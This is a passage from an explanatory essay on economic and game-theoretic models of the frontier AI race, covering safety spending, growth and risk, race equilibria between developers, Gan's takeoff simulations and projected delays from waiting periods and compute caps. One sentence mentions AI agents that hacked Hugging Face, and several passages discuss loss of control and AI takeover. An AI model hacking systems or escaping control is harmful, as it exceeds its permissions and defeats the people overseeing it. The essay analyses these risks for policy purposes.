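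Jones's planner can only adopt the AI now or never, which limits how far this result counts against the impersonal case for patience. A planner who could wait would not have to accept a 91 percent risk to get the same benefits. One who only wanted more people could also encourage births, without risking extinction. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out safety work, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, allows for pauses. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found some cases in which a pause is best.

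### Paying for safety

Jones (*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, 2025) takes the arrival of advanced AI as given and calculates how much people should pay to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

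In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending still averages above 8 percent. In most cases, spending at least 1 percent is worthwhile, which in the United States is close to $300 billion a year. Jones gives no value to future generations in any of these calculations.

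Spending is a poor investment mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. Jones assumes how much spending would reduce the risk, and nobody knows whether safety research could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year without wasting most of it. But people can accept the calculation without agreeing on how much future generations matter. Shulman and Thornley think this makes ordinary cost-benefit analysis a better guide for democracies than arguments based on how many people could live in the future. Those arguments imply that governments should reduce existential risk even if the present generation has to make extreme sacrifices, while cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more than governments do now.

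### Can faster growth make the world safer?

Jones's models include no danger other than AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object to such models because existing technologies already pose risks, so the world would still be in danger if development stopped. They conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

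Their argument works best for state risk. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology with a 0.5 percent yearly hazard before it becomes safe. If the stage lasts 40 years, the chance of survival is 82 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance rises to 90 percent. Going back would not help, because a world returned to its condition in 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024, an earlier version of the paper).

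All this assumes that the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to pass because people accept stricter limits on dangerous technology as they grow richer. Extra consumption becomes less valuable to them, and they have more to lose. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve when they describe pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. Otherwise people continue to value extra consumption too much, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

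The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the present danger is temporary. According to *Summary*, a forum digest of his paper, he considers three arguments that it is, including the Kuznets curve, and finds none convincing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids Thorstad's criticism of an earlier draft. However, their model describes what a sensible planner would do, which is not evidence that governments will do the same.

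Even if they are right, the benefit of speed is small in their example. They set γ at 1.5 and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of lasting survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of just over 1 percent from the leap itself would cancel this gain, and the one-time risk from advanced AI could easily be larger.

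Under step risk, every new technology is an experiment with a fixed chance of disaster. Developing technology twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. Only stopping development reduces it, because the later experiments never happen.

The chance of disaster might also depend on how many experiments happen at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard grow with the speed of development raised to a power ζ. If each experiment carries a fixed chance of disaster, ζ is 1. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes the hazard four times as high for half as long, which doubles the total risk. If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total risk. For AI, ζ would be above 1 if researchers need time to learn from one model before they build the next, as supporters of pacing believe, but nobody has measured it. In the 2025 version, which 2PM's *Strategy*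 (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth can raise step risk in this way. The safest speed is then finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

Good safety policy could make speed less dangerous, because one safeguard can sometimes cover many experiments. Testing wastewater for new diseases, for example, protects people whichever laboratory a disease comes from. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that other safeguards, such as equipment, must be supplied to each laboratory separately.

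Their result for state risk also requires all technology to speed up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve over time at a pace that doesn't depend on how fast other technology advances. Speeding up the dangerous technology can then make catastrophe certain where humanity might otherwise have survived. AI development would resemble this example if models improved faster while alignment research continued at its old pace. A general argument for growth therefore gives little support for speeding up AI in particular.

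### One planner for the whole world

All these calculations assume a single planner who sets the pace for everyone. In a race, each government or company weighs its own dangers. Suppose a government sees a 1 percent yearly chance that a rival will destroy it, while humanity faces a yearly hazard of 0.1 percent. If safety work lowers the risk from launching by 10 percent a year, then under Binder's rule the government should launch once that risk falls to 9 percent, but humanity would do best to wait until it reaches 1 percent. A safety breakthrough that cut the risk from 15 to 9 percent could then lead the government to launch about 22 years too early for everyone else.

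Rivalry also weakens the argument that wealth brings safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of Aschenbrenner's work, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive people to build dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". Growing richer reduces people's desire for more wealth without reducing their fear of a hostile neighbour. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that slower development could lower total risk if policy failed badly enough and for long enough. A race that no government felt able to leave could be such a failure.

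## Game theory of when rivals slow down

The usual explanation for the AI race is that a developer who slows down will lose to one who doesn't. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, notes that this argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither defected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) turns the argument into a formula, in which a country's security is

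own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The positive number ψ measures how strongly the two countries are rivals. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so doing more of this work makes a country less secure, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore cut safety work to the minimum.

The formula leaves out the disaster itself. If racing ends in catastrophe, the winner loses its profits too, so even a company that cares only about money has some reason to slow down. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the danger and on what its rivals do. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks. In a prisoner's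 dilemma, each developer does better by continuing whatever the others do, so a developer who would stop if the others stopped is not in one.

### Trading safety for the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that all the teams share.

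Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, taking more risk rarely changes who wins.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain equals the cost when

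s = μ / (en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team wins less often, so its own precautions matter less often. Greater enmity also reduces safety, because losing is worse for each team.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

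| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is more dangerous here when everyone knows every team's capability. The strongest team then always wins, but the smaller its lead, the more risk it has to take to stay in front. A team that doesn't know any team's capability can't tell when a small risk would decide the race.

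These patterns have exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own, though it is always safest if they know no one's, including their own.

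Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through trust, shared technology and joint projects. Companies could also sign a windfall clause, a pledge to share extreme profits if they ever earn them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model and finds that firms become more willing to sign as the race gets more dangerous, because the clause can then remove more risk.

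It is harder to keep rivals ignorant, and some kinds of openness may help. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom argued that publishing source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could make the race closer, leaving the winner less able to use any safety method that causes delay. He thought openness about safety methods and goals looked beneficial. Plan A combines full publication with a deal that slows everyone down.

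### More firms or fewer

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so advanced AI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Speed lets any firm succeed sooner, but a firm with rivals can also use it to win a prize that would otherwise have gone to one of them.

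When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching advanced AI has a negative expected value for the winner. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that success is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone, and the first advanced AI has a 60 percent chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −20 on average and watching a rival win is worth −60, so each firm still wants to win, even though it would prefer that there were no race.

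More resources per firm always bring advanced AI sooner, but they lower the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raise it when the number is above. A government limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a concentrated industry, where firms would have spent some of the extra resources on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also help by giving private firms a reason to be more careful.

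In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach can sometimes get its rivals to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, but a promise the firm could quietly drop would not have this effect. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because a common rule relieves the pressure to sacrifice safety. So even if Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, as Karpf says, they could also benefit its rivals.

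An earlier model by one of the three authors reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in a contest for a prize, and the chance of catastrophe depends on the least restricted technology. A lone developer is the safest, but two rivals are more reckless than three or four, at least when the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. This is because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals.

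The models differ because Polborn's players have no fixed pool of resources to share. For them, the only drawback of a restriction is that it weakens them in the contest. AI developers compete for scarce chips and researchers, but they can also loosen a safeguard without using any resources, so it isn't clear which model describes them better. A merger might reduce the risk when there are five developers but raise it when there are three.

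Competition can even slow firms down. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can make firms release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experience. These results show the direction of each effect, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a calibrated model to estimate the size of some.

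### When two firms can respond to each other

In most of these models, each firm chooses once, but real developers can watch a rival and change their pace. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past progress, so a year of racing adds one unit. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and other preparations, rises at a fixed rate g. If g is 0.5, a year of safety work makes another six months of racing safe.

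There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is beyond it, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good. This is a state risk, so a pause does not remove it until safety work catches up. Until a disaster happens, each firm's yearly profit is proportional to

e^(a × own capability − b × rival's capability)

Here a is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a > b > 0, so both firms earn more if both advance equally. They also assume that g is between 0 and 1, and that the discount rate r is greater than a − b, which keeps the total value of future profits finite.

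Suppose the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant h and both firms are level at the threshold. If they pace, advancing together at speed g, their profits grow at g(a − b) a year without danger, whereas racing raises growth to a − b but exposes them to the hazard. Both prefer pacing only if h is greater than (1 − g)(a − b), the growth that racing adds. If h is smaller, a promise to pace can't last, because either firm can race alone and do at least as well as if both raced.

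A firm may also slow down while its rival keeps racing. Suppose the firm is at the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival. If it slows to the speed of safety work, it avoids all danger until the rival catches up. The rival advances equally fast either way, so the leader gives up only the growth from its own capability, (1 − g)a. If h is greater than this, the leader gains by slowing for a while, even if the rival never does.

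These two cutoffs divide the possible outcomes into three regions. An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither firm can gain by changing only its own plan. Here, each plan depends only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold.

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If h is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
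- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

With the invented values g = 0.5, a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, the lower cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 percent a year, and the upper cutoff is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percent. These values meet the theorem's conditions, but the discount rate r must also be above 10 percent. At r = 15 percent, pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)), or 10 years of current profit, and racing together is worth 1/(r + h − (a − b)).

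| Hazard beyond the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 12.5 years of profit | 10 years of profit | Racing |
| 10% a year | 6.7 years of profit | 10 years of profit | Racing or pacing |
| 20% a year | 4 years of profit | 10 years of profit | Pacing |

Firms may therefore race even when a disaster would hurt all of them. If racing carries a 3 percent risk of disaster each year, the risk over ten years is 26 percent, but the firms still race because the extra profit is worth more to them than avoiding that risk. On an impersonal view, that would be far too much risk for a few years of faster growth.

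When racing carries a 10 percent annual hazard, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but they can still end up racing. A leader facing a rival that will race regardless would avoid the 10 percent hazard by slowing down but lose 15 percent a year in growth, so it keeps racing. If it expects the rival to slow down in response, it earns more by slowing down. Public commitments could make a real difference by changing what each firm expects. At a 3 percent hazard, commitments would achieve little without enforcement, because each firm would still want to break them.

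The pacing equilibrium requires the leader to let its rival catch up. The rival keeps racing until it does, and then both firms advance with the threshold. Like Plan A, this would give up the lead that Amodei wants to protect.

Even firms willing to pace may not start if they are already far beyond the threshold. They would have to pause until safety work caught up, earning no growth and remaining exposed to the danger the whole time. In the example with a 10 percent hazard, two evenly matched firms pause if safety work can catch up within about 3.2 years and keep racing if it needs longer.

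Firms can also base their plans on a rival's past behavior. They might pace until one of them stops, then race forever. This threat sustains pacing only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing, so the lower cutoff stays the same. In the 10 percent example, the firms could earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. That would bring the danger back, so the best agreement for the firms is not the safest one for everyone else.

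### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms that pace give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 5 and 15 percent to 2 and 6 percent. A 10 percent hazard, which previously allowed constant racing, then rules it out. Alignment research could therefore make firms more willing to slow down, as well as making their models safer.

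This effect has a limit if the danger grows with distance from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even when safety work is almost as fast as racing, because firms that race stay only slightly beyond the threshold, where the danger is small.

Patience also helps firms sustain pacing, but only when the hazard grows over time. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. Suppose instead that the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of racing. At a discount rate of 12 percent, the race is as bad for the firms as a constant hazard of 7.3 percent, so they can sustain pacing. At 30 percent, it is as bad as a constant hazard of 3.7 percent, so they race. Impatient firms give little weight to the later years, when most of the danger comes. A company that must repay large debts soon may behave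 like an impatient one.

### Rivals who hide their progress

Frontier developers use new models internally before they release them, so rivals learn late that one of them has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, and assume that rivals can see only deployed models. A firm that secretly races during the delay gains a lead that its rival can't close, because both can race equally fast once the rival finds out.

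Pacing can withstand a longer delay when the hazard is higher. In the worked example, the longest delay it can withstand is about 5.75 years at a hazard of 10 percent a year, one year at 6 percent, and six months at 5.5 percent. Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is barely worthwhile. Pacing fails below the lower hazard cutoff even without secrecy, and above the upper cutoff it can withstand any delay, although joint racing is also an equilibrium whenever there is a delay.

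Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten the delay. But Fudenberg and Koh assume a model is dangerous only once a firm deploys it, which was not true of the agents that hacked Hugging Face.

When firms can react to each other, transparency gives each a reason not to speed up, because its rival will notice and can respond. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose once and can't react, so they learn only how close the race is. Transparency is therefore more useful when it comes with an agreement or some other expectation of restraint.

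Even then, faster detection can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither races past a certain point. With a delay, each prefers to stop second, and a very long delay can keep both racing until disaster.

Mistrust makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. In one of their illustrations, a disaster has a 63 percent chance of occurring within a year, and news that a firm has stopped takes two years on average to reach its rival. If each firm sees less than about a 9 percent chance that its rival would ever stop, both race until disaster. Above about 17 percent, a firm would rather stop first than race forever. Between these thresholds, they may stop together or never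 stop. The thresholds are this low only because the assumed danger is so extreme.

If a firm can learn sooner whether its rival has stopped, stopping first is safer, but the firm also loses less by waiting to see what the rival does. With trust at about 8 percent, the two firms could agree to stop at the same moment if this news took longer than about 2.3 years to arrive. With faster news, each would rather wait for proof, and the agreement would fail. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news arrives within about seven months. Slightly better monitoring could therefore be worse than none, though good monitoring would still help.

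### If one firm sees little danger

The results in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* depend on simplifying assumptions. The model has only two firms, and adding a third would presumably make pacing harder, because any one of them could break it. The firms also lose only their profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if the firms cared about the harm to everyone else. They think their results might apply to the United States and China, but neither country is competing only for profit. A government that feared its rival's victory as much as a disaster would be harder to restrain, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model with high enmity.

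The model also assumes that companies can't control safety progress. In reality, a company can move researchers from safety to capabilities, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which would speed up the race and slow the threshold's movement. If the companies had to pay for safety progress, each might leave the work to the other, since both would benefit whichever one did it.

The most doubtful assumption is that both firms agree on how dangerous it is to go beyond the threshold. The theorem doesn't cover disagreement, but the same calculations suggest that it can lead both firms to race. Suppose one firm in the worked example thinks the hazard is 2 percent a year and the other thinks it is 10 percent. The first firm values racing together at 14.3 years of profit and pacing together at 10, so it races. The second firm then races too, because its estimate is below the 15 percent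 at which slowing alone would be the better choice. It does so even though it thinks ten years of racing would bring a 63 percent chance of disaster.

Similarly, all the players in Polborn's model end up equally reckless, at a level set only by the one who values winning most. The players differ in how much they value winning rather than in how they judge the danger, but a firm that thinks the danger is small will accept the same kind of risk.

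If the careful firm thought the hazard was 20 percent, it would slow down for as long as it was ahead. With g = 0.5, a lead worth six months of racing would last a year. After that, the sceptical rival would pass the threshold whatever the careful firm did, so the careful firm would start racing again because slowing down would no longer reduce the danger. A threat to race would not deter the sceptic, which prefers a race anyway. The careful firm would have to convince the sceptic that the danger is real, or persuade a government to bind them both.

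## Simulations of how much time a rule would buy

A government planning a rule for all AI developers would need to know how much time each possible rule would gain and how much that time would lower the risk. The economist Li Gan estimates both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a simulation of the AI race published in November 2026. The AI Futures Project has run several proposed rules through its own forecasting model. Both models start from judgments about the future rather than measurements. Gan also takes key inputs from the project, so agreement between the two models is weak evidence that either is right.

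### How Gan's model works

Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A capability index F runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Racing companies give 45 percent to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Their total computing power doubles every six months, however they use it. Capability grows at the speed

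θ × 10^F × √(research share × total computing power)

where θ is a constant. Because of the square root, four times the computing power only doubles the speed. The factor 10^F represents AI's own contribution to research, which makes progress ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same computing power. Racing companies take about 15 months over the first half of the index and only three over the second.

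Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which grows by 0.086 a month. The hazard is

(state risk + step risk per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger of every later model by 64 percent. A company that slows down therefore reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge, but spends more months exposed to the state risk at that level.

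Gan scales the hazard so that racing through the whole period carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic failure or loss of control over AI. State risk and step risk contribute equally, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Gan counts no danger after the period ends, assuming that an AI this capable, if people still control it, can help align its successors.

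### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business of some value, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Finishing early raises a company's chance of winning the prize, from a third to 55 percent if it finishes a year ahead of two level rivals.

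The common rule in this model is the single research share that would maximise the three companies' combined value.

| | Research share | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly ends capability research at first, because a share of 0.06 percent leaves it about one eight-hundredth of the computing power that racing companies use. Total computing power keeps growing, but under Gan's assumptions the companies would need almost five years to reach the amount of research computing racers start with. By month 69, safety knowledge has removed 99.7 percent of the danger a given model would otherwise pose, compared with 79 percent after 18 months of racing.

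In practice this is much closer to the pause that Amodei rejects than to the pacing he recommends. It is also what the companies would choose for purely commercial reasons, if they could bind one another. Gan gives no weight to the rest of humanity's losses in a catastrophe or to the customers and patients who have to wait for better AI. Counting the losses would favour more caution, and counting the wait would favour less.

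The model leaves out China. Lifland and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up if American ones stopped, but the common rule requires more than four years of delay. The version that caps delay at 12 months is therefore a better guide to what the United States could do alone, and the chance of catastrophe in that version is still 47 percent.

Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that probability to 3.8 percent with a research share of 0.72 percent, which stretches the takeoff period to about 48 months by Gan's formula. The rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69, but capability research still almost stops at first.

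### The prize and the harm to others

Racing companies go faster than the common rule because each wants the prize and each ignores most of the harm its speed does to the others. Gan separates these two causes by asking how much safety a month of delay has to bring before a company will accept it.

The companies discount later income by 3 percent a year, so under the common rule another month costs them 0.25 percent of their future value. They accept the extra month if it raises the chance of survival by at least that proportion.

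A company that slows down alone makes only its own research safer, so it gets a third of the safety that all three would get by slowing together. One month's delay also lowers its chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. Since the prize makes up half of what the company expects to earn, its value falls by 2.5 percent, or 2.75 percent with the 0.25 percent for discounting. The company therefore accepts the delay only if the same delay by all three would raise the chance of survival by three times as much, or about 8.3 percent.

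If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the companies would put only 0.33 percent of their computing into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. If they still competed for the prize but each counted the full harm from its own research, they would choose 3.1 percent, and the probability would be 33 percent. They choose 50 percent only when they compete for the prize and each counts just a third of the harm, because a company that does so will accept three times as much danger for the same gain.

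The prize explains much of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but its share depends on which motive Gan removes first. The prize accounts for 91 percent of the gap if it is removed first and 39 percent if the uncounted harm is removed first, an average of 65 percent. In the 25 percent case the average falls to 44 percent, so the prize is the larger cause only if the danger is high.

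Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the reward for a head start at whatever level makes that their best choice. These percentages therefore do not show that real companies race for the prize. The calculation does show that, in the baseline, impatience and uncounted harm are much too weak to explain such a fast race.

### Changing the number of companies, or the conduct of one

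With two companies instead of three, each puts 11 percent of its computing into capability research, and the catastrophe probability is 53 percent. With four or five, each puts all the computing that safety work does not use into capability research, and the probability rises to 81 percent. To isolate the effect on incentives, Gan assumes that the number of companies does not change the industry's total danger at a given speed. If each extra company adds its own danger, each may slow down as rivals join, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five companies. This agrees with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result, although Gan's companies do not share a fixed pool of resources.

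One careful company achieves much less than a rule for all three. If it cuts its research to 0.06 percent while its rivals remain free to choose their pace, they slow from 50 to 35 percent and the catastrophe probability falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. Most of it comes from the careful company's own restraint, since by Gan's formulas the probability would fall to 61 percent even if the rivals did not react. Their slowdown removes only about four more points. The careful company's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent.

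When one of three companies slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a company's other business, and speed up if it is worth less. In the baseline it is worth exactly three times as much, so the rivals don't change speed. This result is discouraging for a race to the top in speed, but it is little evidence about one in safety methods, because the companies in Gan's model cannot copy each other's methods or compete for staff.

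Full openness works much better in the model. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a head start. Each company's research would also raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion as it brought the benefits forward, so each would face the same trade-off as the whole group. All three would then voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication delays restore part of the head start, companies can keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read the published findings.

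Audits that don't limit speed leave companies with the same reason to race. Gan applies this point to the White House accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. If audits led every company to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the companies would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 54 percent. That is a slightly bigger improvement than near-total restraint by one company would bring, but under a common rule the same safety share would lower the probability to 4 percent.

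In that example the companies have nothing left for customers. They lose no income as a result, because Gan gives them none from customers before the takeoff period ends. A real company needs that income and would not switch off its service to race faster, so the model probably exaggerates how far companies would speed up.

A regulator could also shift computing power from customers to safety research while capability research continues on schedule. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that this could cut a 75 percent probability of catastrophe to 51 percent, or a 25 percent probability to 14 percent. Under the most effective rule, most of the extra safety work happens early. If this is right, a government could remove a large part of the risk without slowing AI down, although customers would get less service in the meantime.

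### What the numbers depend on

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies come from a worked example by Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. They offered the figures "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. They also supposed that a strict regime of safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect, and derives the speed of safety progress from that.

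Changing the length of the takeoff period does not reverse the main comparison. The reward for a head start is the same throughout this table.

| Takeoff at 50% research | Racing companies take | Risk when racing | Common rule takes | Risk under common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 8% |
| 18 months | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 6% |
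| 36 months | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 4% |

The common rule also remains much less risky than racing under moderate changes in how productive safety research is. If the research is twice as productive as in the baseline, racing carries a 44 percent risk and the common rule 3.5 percent. If it is a quarter less productive, the figures are 89 and 7 percent. At half the baseline productivity, Gan finds no stable outcome in which the companies all behave alike. With no safety learning, even the common rule would not slow anyone down, because delay would only prolong the exposure.

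Even the lower of these rates is high. In the baseline, safety research removes 64 percent of the remaining danger each year for almost six years, although the companies barely improve their models for most of that time. Bostrom assumed 5 or 10 percent a year until researchers can study the dangerous system itself. At 10 percent a year, 69 months of work would remove less than half the danger of a given model. If researchers can learn little from weak models, Gan's common rule would probably help much less.

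Gan cannot make the model fit if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, because no reward for a head start then makes 50 percent the companies' best research share. Each month with a dangerous model carries so much risk in these short takeoffs that companies rush partly to limit their exposure. With the baseline reward, they put everything they can into research. This is a serious gap because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months.

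The fit also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, because impatience and uncounted harm are then enough to push companies past 50 percent without any prize. The median estimate in surveys of AI researchers is 5 to 10 percent, though Gan argues that the probability at full speed should be higher than a general estimate.

Across the cases Gan calculates, racing is faster and more dangerous than a common rule. In each of Gan's three examples, restraint by one company achieves far less than the same restraint by all. The 69 months, the 6 percent and the share of the blame assigned to the prize depend much more on the inputs than these two results do. Gan's companies also set their pace only once, so the model cannot show whether they could keep each other to a slower pace by watching and responding, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sometimes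 can.

### How far a waiting period would delay AI

The AI Futures Project estimates the effect of narrower rules that politicians and companies are already discussing. In December 2026 Lifland published its projections for Amodei's waiting period on the use of new models in AI research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait like Anthropic's would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if it stayed in force throughout.

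These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland also calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous, because they have the rule start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company that improved its models in many small steps might avoid much of the delay.

The delays are about a third of those Häggström got by adding up six consecutive waits, because research continues with the older models during each wait. The longer wait would therefore gain less than six months of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment work.

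Delaying one model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, has a much smaller effect. Lifland projects that a six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect. The delay holds back only one model, once, and researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime and use the improvements when the run begins.

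A waiting period affects every generation of models, and it slows progress more as AI does more of the research. As an invented example, if better models double the speed of research every 300 days, a company using models that are 75 days old does research 16 percent more slowly than it would with the newest ones. If the speed doubles every 75 days, the same wait halves the company's speed. This is why the projected delay grows between the automation of AI research and the automation of office work. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development therefore have little reason to oppose the rule, since on their view it would hardly slow anything.

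Limiting computing power slows research from the first day, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid self-improvement by about a year. They think the cap would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend the year arranging something more lasting.

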